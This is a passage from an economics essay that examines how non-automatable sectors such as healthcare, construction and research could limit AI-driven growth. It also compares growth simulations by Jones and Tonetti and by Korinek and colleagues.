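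The episode is a good guide to how doctors will behave but a worse one to how patients will. Insurers used their algorithms to refuse care, and research found no consistent savings, so patients had nothing to gain by supporting the algorithms. A patient who gets an immediate answer from a chatbot instead of waiting three weeks for an appointment has a reason to support the technology, and can use its advice without a hospital's permission. The protections seem likely to weaken first in advice, which patients can get elsewhere, and last in prescribing and surgery, where the law controls access. A ten-year forecast should probably assume that many of them survive, but a forty-year forecast should not.

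### A value of f for healthcare

If AI can make only half of healthcare abundant, measured by spending, f falls from 0.18 to 0.09 in the simplest calculation. With σ at 0.5 and free movement, that would raise the ceiling from 31 to 123 times today's output.

This calculation treats the automated half of healthcare as part of everything else. It assumes that patients can replace nursing with free diagnoses as easily as households can replace healthcare with holidays. But healthcare tasks are complements, because a patient with a broken hip needs someone or something to read the scan, perform the operation, provide the nursing and write the discharge letter.

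In the extreme case, where every treatment needs a fixed amount of each task, healthcare works like Clancy's assembly line. If half of the work is automated, the same staff can treat twice as many patients, provided that those who did the automated tasks can retrain for the remaining ones. Without that retraining, they can treat no more patients than before.

One way to express this is as the value of f that would give the same ceiling in the original formula. The table gives these values for different levels of σ between the tasks within healthcare, with σ between healthcare and everything else held at 0.5. In the first row, a quarter of healthcare is abundant, which is roughly what would happen if AI took over all the administration and nothing else.

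| Part of healthcare that resists | Simple calculation (σ within healthcare = 0.5) | σ within healthcare = 0.3, workers move | σ within healthcare near 0, workers move | σ within healthcare near 0, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 0.135 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| A quarter | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Complementary tasks roughly double the effective f when AI takes over three-quarters of healthcare, but they have much less effect when it takes over only a quarter. The last column shows the weak-link argument in its strictest form, which holds only while nobody can move into the tasks AI can't do. That may be true of surgery for a decade, but it is hardly true of home care, where training takes weeks.

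To bring the resisting part down to half, AI would have to remove nearly all the cost of administration and an equal amount from diagnosis, advice, prescribing and the products that healthcare buys from other industries. That looks technically plausible, though today's payment rules discourage it. An f of 0.11 to 0.16 therefore seems reasonable for American healthcare over the next few decades, or 0.18 if change comes too fast for either the staff or the rules to adapt. Getting f much below 0.1 would probably require robots that can nurse, or drugs and vaccines that prevent the illnesses that now need nursing.

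## Examining the other candidates: services, suppliers, machine makers and research

American healthcare alone gives a non-automated share (f) of about 0.11 to 0.18, which is too small to prevent decades of fast growth unless workers cannot move into healthcare. But other sectors may also be hard to automate, and some affect growth more than their size suggests because other industries depend on what they supply. A shortage of electricity, building workers, lorries or chips can stop a car factory or a data centre, while a shortage of nurses does not, because patients are the final users of nearly all healthcare.

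### How a small supplier can limit everyone else

According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small productivity gain in one sector raises total output by the gain multiplied by the ratio of the sector's sales to GDP. If a sector's sales equal 3% of GDP and it becomes 1% more productive, GDP rises by 0.03%. The theorem uses sales instead of value added because the gain applies to everything the sector produces. A steelworks that buys $80 million of ore and power and sells $100 million of steel has a value added of only $20 million, but if it gets 1% more steel from the same inputs, the extra steel is worth $1 million.

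Losing a tenth of America's electricity would surely do more harm than losing a tenth of Walmart, even though the electricity industry and the retailer have about the same sales, roughly 3% of GDP, as Baqaee (2021) notes in *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics*. The theorem implies that a small setback to either would do the economy the same harm, but it assumes perfect competition and doesn't hold for large changes, which alter the sales shares themselves. An electricity shortage raises the price so much that electricity's share of sales rises, whereas Walmart's share falls when it falters because shoppers go elsewhere.

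Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large changes by tracking how sales shares move. The effect on GDP is roughly the change in productivity multiplied by the average of the sales share before and after. Suppose productivity in electricity falls 10% and the industry's sales share rises from 3% to 9%. The loss is about 10% × 6%, or 0.6% of GDP, twice the 0.3% that the theorem gives. If Walmart's productivity also falls 10% but its share drops from 3% to 1%, the loss is only about 0.2%.

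Oil is Baqaee and Farhi's example of a small essential input. Allowing for these effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. This is roughly the result we would expect if oil's share of sales more than quadrupled during a shock. In the long run, the same mechanism is the Baumol effect, which they estimate reduced cumulative American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Duernecker and colleagues used a different method and found a similar figure of 18%.

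The CES formula implies that an input can hold back growth even if it accounts for a small share of spending. If an input makes up 3% of spending, buyers can hardly do without it (σ of 0.1), and its supply cannot grow, then unlimited abundance of everything else raises total output only 1.5-fold. If workers and capital can move freely into producing it, the ceiling rises to 49 times today's output. A small supplier is therefore a serious constraint until new capacity is built, and a weak one afterwards. Baqaee likewise stresses that the damage depends on how quickly workers and capital can move between sectors.

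Electricity and healthcare limit the economy in different ways, although the formula treats them alike. A shortage of electricity stops factories from making ten times as many cars. If nursing is scarce instead, factories still make those cars, but GDP rises less because people value the extra cars less.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Memory chips recently showed how sharply spending on a small input can rise when a fast-growing industry cannot do without it. Revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Those figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. At an annual rate, DRAM revenue went from about 0.15% to 0.65% of world GDP, which is roughly $120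 trillion.

By Hulten's theorem, 10% more memory would have added about 0.015% to world output a year earlier and would add about 0.065% now, which is more than four times as much but still tiny. We cannot infer σ from these figures, because the shortage came from a surge in demand and buyers would have wanted more memory even at the old price.

Other buyers of memory chips have had to make do with fewer. Global shipments of personal computers fell 20% in twelve months (Hale, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*). A household can keep its old laptop for another year, but a data centre is useless without memory, so the chips go to the data centres. This is a kind of substitution, and it lets AI investment continue while other industries go short of memory.

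The chip maker Micron expects the memory chip shortage to worsen through 2028 and has already committed most of next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). But high prices also pay for new factories, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes both the present shortages and the risk of later overcapacity. Such a bottleneck can slow growth for several years, but it is poor evidence for a permanent limit, because no law or customer preference prevents firms from making more chips.

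### Machines that make machines

A slow healthcare sector also need not stop investment, which counts toward GDP along with consumption. If firms can build machines without healthcare's output, the stock of machines can keep growing however scarce nurses become.

Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray that makes the condition precise. In the model, robots can do a worker's job in ordinary production, but making robots also takes machines and labour. If only people can supply that labour, robots raise the limit on output without removing it, and growth stops when no more people are available to make robots.

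Growth can continue indefinitely if robots are good enough at building other robots. For example, if a robot does half as much work in a robot factory as a person, an additional person with plenty of equipment must add more than two robots to the factory's output, so that an additional robot adds more than one. Mookherjee and Ray call this the von Neumann singularity condition, after the mathematician who studied self-replicating machines. Once the economy meets this condition, output grows at a steady rate that depends on how much people save, even with no new inventions.

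Suppose healthcare has come to dominate consumption, which therefore grows only 1% a year. Suppose also that investment is still 20% of GDP, close to its current US level, and that the output of investment goods grows 20% a year. GDP then grows 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8% a year. In the earlier example without investment, growth drifts down towards 1%.

The result depends on people continuing to invest a fifth of their income. Trammell and Korinek assume a constant saving rate, noting that the rate has been roughly constant in developed countries for a century. But people invest to consume later. If they mainly want nursing, and more machines do not provide it, they have less reason to build the machines. Investment would hold up better if machines could do part of the nursing, or if people wanted them for something else, such as defence or space travel.

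Construction is more of a problem here than healthcare, because structures make up roughly two-fifths of American private investment. If output of structures grew 2% a year and output of other investment goods 20%, investment in the example would grow 12.8% and GDP 3.4%. Unlike nurses, builders and electricians can slow the production of machines, because a data centre needs a building and a power line as well as chips.

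### Slow research

The main growth example assumes that productivity outside healthcare rises 20% a year. Some of that growth could come from spreading existing technology, but sustaining that rate for long requires new inventions, and AI may automate only part of the work of inventing. A bottleneck in research is more serious than one in healthcare because it slows productivity growth in every sector that depends on new ideas.

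Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that all contribute to progress, some done by people and some by machines. He assumes that laboratories divide a fixed research budget among these tasks to get the fastest progress. In his central case, σ between research tasks is 0.5. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. He first supposes that these inputs become infinitely productive while people keep all their present tasks. Progress would then be (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast.

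That is the ceiling formula with free movement, f^(−1/(1−σ)), where f is now the share of the research budget that goes to people, two-thirds. Here the formula gives the limit on how fast technology improves, whereas for healthcare it gave the limit on how rich the economy could become.

Even 2.25 is probably too high for better AI alone, because the non-labour third of the budget includes telescopes, centrifuges, buildings and electricity. If AI could replace only half of those inputs, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. The larger gains come from taking over tasks that people do now:

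| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up in research requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times. Labour productivity in the United States has grown about 2% a year, so research would have to speed up roughly tenfold to produce the 20% a year in the main growth example.

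The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones's study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared research teams with different members, not laboratories with different machines, so it is an indirect guide to AI. Benjamin Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to solve a large statistical problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced a million times faster. This is good evidence that one very fast tool does little by itself, but weaker evidence about AI that takes over many research tasks together.

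The limits also vary between fields. Pure mathematics and software design are almost entirely thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously, but drug development and particle physics need experiments. Because the economy combines the results of many fields, slow progress in medicine would pull down the average a second time, even if software advanced quickly. He calls this a "double bottleneck". Ideas also tend to get harder to find, so an initial speed-up would probably fade.

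This model takes improvements in AI as given and keeps the research budget fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead includes two feedback loops from progress to research. Advances in one research sector make others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

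A hypothetical example shows how small differences can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose AI does all software research, so that doubling the software's quality has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. If each doubling in quality is 1.7 times as hard as the one before, it takes about 85% as long, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling is 2.3 times as hard, it takes 15% longer, and progress slows. But if better software also raises output enough to pay for 20% more computing each time, research effort grows 2.4-fold per doubling, and progress accelerates even when each doubling is 2.3 times as hard.

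In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. They find that this still happens with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the simulation is better evidence about the direction of change than about output in year six. It shows that a slow start in most research fields need not keep growth slow, provided that software progress is self-reinforcing and its benefits reach the other fields. Benjamin Jones's ceilings are the better guide where those benefits do not reach other fields.

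### Restrepo's two kinds of work

Some work could resist automation without holding back growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or its value. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. The paper's possible bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, infrastructure, science and national security. Its examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts, design, customer support and judicial work.

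The CES formula cannot represent supplementary work. For any fixed σ, even one above one, the price of a sector with fixed output rises without limit as everything else grows, so every sector is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Anyone who thinks people will stop wanting more of some service needs a different formula, which will give a more optimistic forecast.

Restrepo puts healthcare on neither list. His informal test is whether people would treat a cut in supply as an absolute crisis. They clearly would for emergency surgery and epidemic control, but not for private rooms or longer chats with the doctor. Hall and Jones argue that richer people value an extra year of life more, which also suggests a bottleneck, at least for care that prolongs life. So healthcare seems to be a mixture in which the most essential care is a bottleneck.

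In Restrepo's model, a bottleneck does not stop growth permanently. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work with a finite amount of computing power. Because computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power. He applies this argument to care too, and doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

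This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of a finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) relaxes that assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is comparatively easy for machines, while seeing, walking and handling objects are hard. In the paper's illustrative economy, automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of mental work. If computing power grows 22% a year, as the paper assumes, machines become able to take over the mental work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92. If it doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. If some essential physical task could never be automated, people would keep a lasting share of income and growth would depend partly on their productivity.

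### The other slow sectors

The table gives rough sizes for the American sectors most likely to resist AI. All the shares except healthcare's are rounded estimates based on the national accounts for the mid-2020s.

| Sector | Share of final spending | Share of value added | Productivity record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 18% | 7% | Roughly 0.5% to 2% a year after adjusting for health |
| Education | 6% | 1% (private only) | More staff per pupil |
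| Government other than education | 10% | 11% (including public schools) | Mostly unmeasured |
| Construction (private, in the spending column) | 6% | 4% | Falling since about 1970 |
| Restaurants and hotels | 5% | 3% | Slightly negative for restaurants |
| Childcare, personal care, arts and similar services | 4% | 4% | Slow, and hard to measure |
| Total | 49% | 30% | |

**Education.** American public schools had about 22 pupils per teacher in 1970 and have about 15 now. By that measure, productivity has fallen by almost a third, although parents and teachers wanted the smaller classes. AI can already explain algebra to one child at a time. But schools also look after children while their parents work, and both the law and most parents require adults for that, so robots would change little. Universities could cut more labour than schools could, if employers came to accept qualifications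 from cheaper courses.

**Construction.** The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, and concluded that the decline is real, not a measurement error. Every site is different, much of the work is physical, and planning rules limit what firms may build. AI can already speed up design and permit applications. Robots that could work on an untidy site would transform the sector, and few customers care whether a person laid the bricks. Construction therefore probably has more to gain from robots than any other slow sector.

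**Government.** Statisticians mostly measure government output by its cost, because services such as police patrols and tax inspections have no market price. If AI let a tax office do twice the work with the same staff, measured output would hardly change, and it would fall if the office did the same work with half the staff. Government could therefore hold down GDP growth even while its services improved. AI can do much of government's paperwork, so resistance to automation comes mainly from law, politics and the wish to have a person answer for decisions about liberty or force.

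**Personal care and childcare.** Many American states limit how many infants each nursery worker can look after, which caps productivity. Care also involves lifting, washing and feeding, and it requires trust. Robots could take over much of the cleaning and lifting before families trusted them with a baby, so each carer might look after more elderly people long before nursery workers could look after more infants.

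**Services valued for human contact.** Kitchens and hotel laundries are good candidates for robots, but a waiter in an expensive restaurant or a singer on stage is part of what the customer pays for. Imas expects such relational goods to take a growing share of spending as people get richer, which would slow measured growth. Restrepo treats live performance and hospitality as supplementary work, where the cost of replacing workers with machines limits their wages. They disagree about whether any amount of computing can replace the knowledge that a person did the work. Many listeners accept recorded music as a substitute for a performance, but concerts still draw crowds, so the substitute is not complete.

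### Adding them up

Some activities fit more than one sector, so within each column, the table counts each activity in only one row to avoid double counting. Public schools belong to government in the value-added data and to education in the spending data. Public insurance pays for some home care, which is already included in healthcare's 18%, and a new public road belongs to both construction and government.

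The two totals, 49% of spending and 30% of value added, differ but lead to similar limits on output when each is paired with its own σ. If workers can move between sectors, the 49% share with a σ of 0.5 limits output to about 4 times today's level, and the 30% share with a σ near zero limits it to 3.3 times. For healthcare alone, the same two methods gave limits of 31 and 15 times today's level.

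AI will affect these sectors too. If it made a fifth of their work abundant, the non-automated share would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40. A range of 0.40 to 0.50 seems reasonable for a future with excellent software and weak robots. The total excludes housing. Rents, which mostly pay for existing buildings and land, would add about another tenth of GDP.

The next table repeats the main growth example for different values of f. Productivity again grows 20% a year in the fast sectors and 1% in the slow ones, σ is 0.5, and workers move freely.

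| Non-automated share | Growth at the start | Years of growth above 10% | Growth after 20 years | Output after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (healthcare alone) | 16.6% | 19 | 9.5% | 23 |
| 0.30 | 14.3% | 11 | 6.6% | 10.8 |
| 0.40 | 12.4% | 6 | 5.0% | 6.8 |
| 0.50 | 10.5% | 1 | 3.9% | 4.7 |

Double-digit growth lasts almost two decades if healthcare is the only slow sector, but only one to six years if all the slow sectors are included, even though technology in the rest of the economy improves just as fast. Letting workers move freely between sectors also helps less when more sectors are slow. It can multiply the amount of care more than fivefold if only healthcare is slow, but if half the economy is slow, workers from the other half can at most double the slow half's workforce.

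The total is less stable than it looks, because one technology could shrink several rows at once. Robots that can do most building work, cooking and cleaning, and some physical care, might cut the slow group's share of spending by 15 percentage points. Starting from a share of 0.50, that would lengthen the period of double-digit growth from about one year to eight. It would also make it easier to build power stations, data centres and more robots.

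## Reading growth simulations: why similar models give 2.5% or 15%

The two papers Charles Jones co-wrote in 2026 report very different growth rates. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, American income per person grows only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows 15% a year by 2030. In both papers, output comes from complementary tasks, so weak links hold back growth. The results differ mainly because machines take over work at different rates.

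### Why steady automation can give steady growth

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published the simplest model of this kind in 2019, partly to explain how a century of automation could coincide with steady growth. Clancy based his assembly line on it. As Jones and Tonetti point out, the productivity of people and machines at each task stays constant in the model, and only the share of tasks that machines do changes.

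As on the assembly line, displaced people move into the remaining tasks. If machines do a share β of all tasks, the workforce produces as much as one that is larger by a factor of

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year has the same effect as adding 2% more workers each year. After seventy years, people do only half of their original tasks, so automating 1% of the remainder covers half as many tasks as in the first year. The effect on growth is still the same because the displaced workers spread over fewer tasks. Growth can therefore stay steady through a century of automation, provided that investors keep adding machines.

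Capital's share of income can also stay steady if the spread of automation raises it as fast as the growing number of machines lowers it.

Full automation is different because output then depends only on the number and productivity of machines. Suppose a country's capital is worth 2.5 years of output, a fifth of output goes into new capital, and 5% of the old capital wears out each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Capital then grows 3% a year. If each machine becomes twice as productive, the same fifth of output buys twice as many new machines, and growth rises to 11%. Another doubling raises it to 27%. If even one essential task still needs people, better machines eventually stop helping.

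The difference between 99% and 100% automation can take a very long time to matter, though. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, an economy where people still do 1% of tasks can grow about 720-fold before it reaches its ceiling.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti extend the 2019 model by letting machines and people each get better at their tasks and letting firms choose when to switch from one to the other. Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, starts by using this model to explain past American growth.

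A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so on the day of the switch the firm saves nothing. The gain comes later. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the machine does the task at half the worker's cost after about twenty years. Jones and Tonetti express this as

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

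Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of productivity. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, a measure of labour's productivity grew 2.3% a year, while machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, moving the displaced workers into other tasks raises labour's productivity by 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4% a year, which leaves −0.1% for baseline growth. Since TFP still grew 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries the paper examines, the gap is at least 3.2 points.

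People show little improvement partly because the official data already exclude the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays much better today than in 1950.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of TFP growth would not have happened. This is the Baumol effect, with the tasks left to people acting as the slow sector. The calculation supports the view that making machines better at tasks they already do brings little growth. It also suggests that the non-automated share should not be treated as fixed, because most growth came from shrinking it.

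These results depend on knowing which tasks machines had taken over and when, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could do in principle. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business, the average share done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

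Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they test what happens if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. The minimum gap between machines and people then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. With a gap that small, freezing automation in 1950 might have reduced growth by less than 0.05 points a year instead of a full point. The reliability of the 87% figure therefore depends on the reliability of ChatGPT's estimate.

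The method also assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox. Long calculations, for example, take people many hours but are easy for machines, so firms have good reason to automate them first. But if the newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, this would have the same effect as halving ChatGPT's estimate, and the gap would again almost vanish.

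The estimates have changed considerably between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which set σ at 0.5, freezing automation would have removed 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Two futures from one model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on finding ideas, and these ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. When machines improve, firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends more on research, which improves machines further. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

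They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Around 2060, income in the model becomes infinite, which means the model is no longer usable.

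The second simulation starts in 2020, but American growth since then has averaged well below 4% a year, so its dates are better read as years after the start. On that reading, growth would explode about forty years after the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. In one case machines eventually do everything, in another about 3% of tasks always need people, and in a third the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. With the private-business numbers, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Whether some tasks resist automation forever matters a lot for growth in the very long run, but it has almost no effect on growth this century if automation is slow. With the computer-industry numbers, it matters by about 2060, because a few permanent human tasks prevent the explosion in growth.

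One number summarises the strength of the flywheel:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. The inputs to Φ are all values at the start of the simulation, and the automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For private business, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4%, Φ is about 2.

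The exact value of Φ for private business is 0.95, which implies steady growth of 19% a year. The simulation that reaches 2.5% in 2075 is therefore heading toward 19%, but extremely slowly. That eventual rate is also very uncertain, since growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90.

A higher σ makes the flywheel stronger. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, growth eventually explodes even with the private-business numbers. Yet the forecasts for the next few decades hardly differ between versions:

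| | January draft | March version | Jones's May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer industry: growth in 2040 | Not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the slides, Jones calls the computer-industry case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the way chips have long doubled in capacity every couple of years. Growth in 2030 in this case is 7.3%, up from 6.1% in March.

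### Is automation about to speed up?

Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He wrote in early March about the January draft, which had only the slow simulation. The later version includes a computer-industry case that partly addresses this objection, but his more specific criticisms apply to both simulations.

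In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task they can do. Coey expects firms to aim research at the tasks that hold back output, because improving those is most profitable. The model includes part of this incentive, since higher wages lead firms to automate more tasks, but its researchers cannot choose to work on a robot nurse instead of a faster chip. The model also has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI itself.

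Coey also doubts that estimates based on the past forty years or more will still hold with AI. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, for example, new ideas may get harder to find more slowly than before. In the private-business simulation, weakening that effect by a third would raise Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an eventual explosion. The explosion could still be decades away, because the computer-industry case takes forty years even with a Φ of 2.

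He also suggests adding digital workers, which investors could multiply much faster than the human population grows. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their model already counts digital workers as machines, so more of them would help only if they could do the tasks that people still do. Coey's point about people and machines working together is harder to answer. The model assigns each task entirely to people or to machines, so it leaves out cases like a nurse who can look after more patients because software watches the monitors. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

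A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. The post describes a version of the paper with σ at 0.2, but argues that the exact value hardly matters because human labour is no longer the weak link once robots can do the remaining human tasks. It also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

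The post's logic is sound, since full automation also removes the human weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, but its timing is much less certain. The post relies partly on the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and extends the trend to physical work. But METR's tasks are largely software, where a program can fail and try again thousands of times with little harm. A robot can't learn to lift patients that way, because dropping one could injure them.

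Full automation would not guarantee 30% growth either. Suppose that growth came from machines improving 10% a year and the amount of capital growing 20%. If a fifth of output were invested and 5% of capital wore out each year, a dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.25 of output a year, three times as much as now. A $40,000 robot that did $60,000 worth of work a year would exceed that, but robots also need buildings, power stations and roads, which produce much less per dollar. According to the post, limits such as energy would still remain. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and slow organisational and political change.

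In his slides, Jones responds to forecasts of rapid change by citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after one won a desert race in 2005. He also argues in a paper that growth speeds up only after "the vast majority of the weak links" have gone, which delays the large gains. The example is good reason to expect slow progress on the last few per cent of a difficult task. It is weaker evidence about robots that can learn many tasks at once, because each driving system learned only to drive.

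### How growth could reach 15% by 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The scenarios cover only a few years and estimate what GDP, wages and unemployment would be if AI took over a given amount of work. The researchers don't assign probabilities to them.

The model puts 62% of workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, office and professional work. In the model, AI has no direct effect on the other 38%, who include builders, cooks and drivers. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

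A simulation's growth estimate depends mostly on the share of all human work that AI can affect, how often people use AI for that work, and how much cheaper AI makes it.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
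| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In mid-2026 people did about 1.4% of work with AI by the same measure, so the extreme scenario requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. It also assumes that AI replaces the worker in 90% of cases where people use it, compared with half in the modest scenario, and that no new human tasks appear.

Growth reaches 15% because most of this change happens at the end. AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, and nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. The 15% is a temporary rate that occurs while GDP is rising to a higher level. If AI did all of today's cognitive work with the same reduction in cost, GDP would be about 2.4 times its level without AI, according to the model's equations. The economy would get there in four or five years at the pace of early 2030. Any further boost to growth would have to come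 from better AI, robots or new inventions.

New inventions contribute very little to growth in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because ideas accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, since they leave out some ways research could speed up automation. Davidson and colleagues include such feedback, and growth in their simulation explodes within six years.

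In the scenarios, GDP also rises less when people cannot change jobs quickly. In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. GDP is 32% above its level without AI, but under the model's equations it would be about 43% above if everyone had a job and could move freely between jobs.

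Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when they expected AI to be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. The median answers roughly match the substantial scenario. They are useful evidence of public opinion, but respondents had no special knowledge of how quickly businesses will adopt AI.

### Which inputs separate the results

Both papers can be compared by the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year. The figures below for the three scenarios are averages from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 and cover only work in which AI replaces the worker.

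| Simulation | σ | Remaining human work automated each year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 0.3 | 1.7% | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 0.3 | 4% at the start | Nearly 10% growth in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.5 | 0.4% | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.5 | 2.4% | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 |
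| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 | 9% | 15% growth in 2030 |

The extreme scenario automates work about five times as fast as American business has since 1950, and about twice as fast as the computer industry has. The comparison is rough because Jones and Tonetti count tasks, while Korinek and colleagues weight them by wages and add AI to an economy that already grows 2% a year.

The papers also use different values of σ, which might explain the gap. To check, we can change one input at a time in the extreme scenario, assuming everyone stays employed.

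| Change to the extreme scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +43% |
| σ of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | +42% |
| AI cuts costs by 26% instead of 55% | +31% |
| Supply of capital responds a third as strongly | +29% |
| People do 4% of work with AI instead of 30% | +4% |

Using Jones and Tonetti's σ makes almost no difference by 2030. The amount of work AI takes over matters far more than anything else in the table. The gain per task matters less than one might expect, because much of the extra output comes from new machines. In the extreme scenario, the economy has about two-thirds more capital in 2030 than it would without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than past saving would allow. They argue that investors around the world can finance data centres and build them in a year or two. The memory-chip shortage suggests this may be optimistic.

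σ barely affects growth in the first few decades, but the January and March versions of Jones and Tonetti's paper show that it can determine whether growth eventually explodes or settles down. Forecasting growth in 2030 therefore requires studying how fast businesses are handing work to AI, while forecasting it in 2100 also requires a good estimate of σ.

### Where healthcare fits in

Neither paper's simulation of the future has a healthcare sector. Each has a single final product, so simulated consumers cannot choose between more nursing and more of everything else. The simulations therefore cannot show whether healthcare's share of spending would rise, how much that would slow growth, or what effect changing licensing rules would have.

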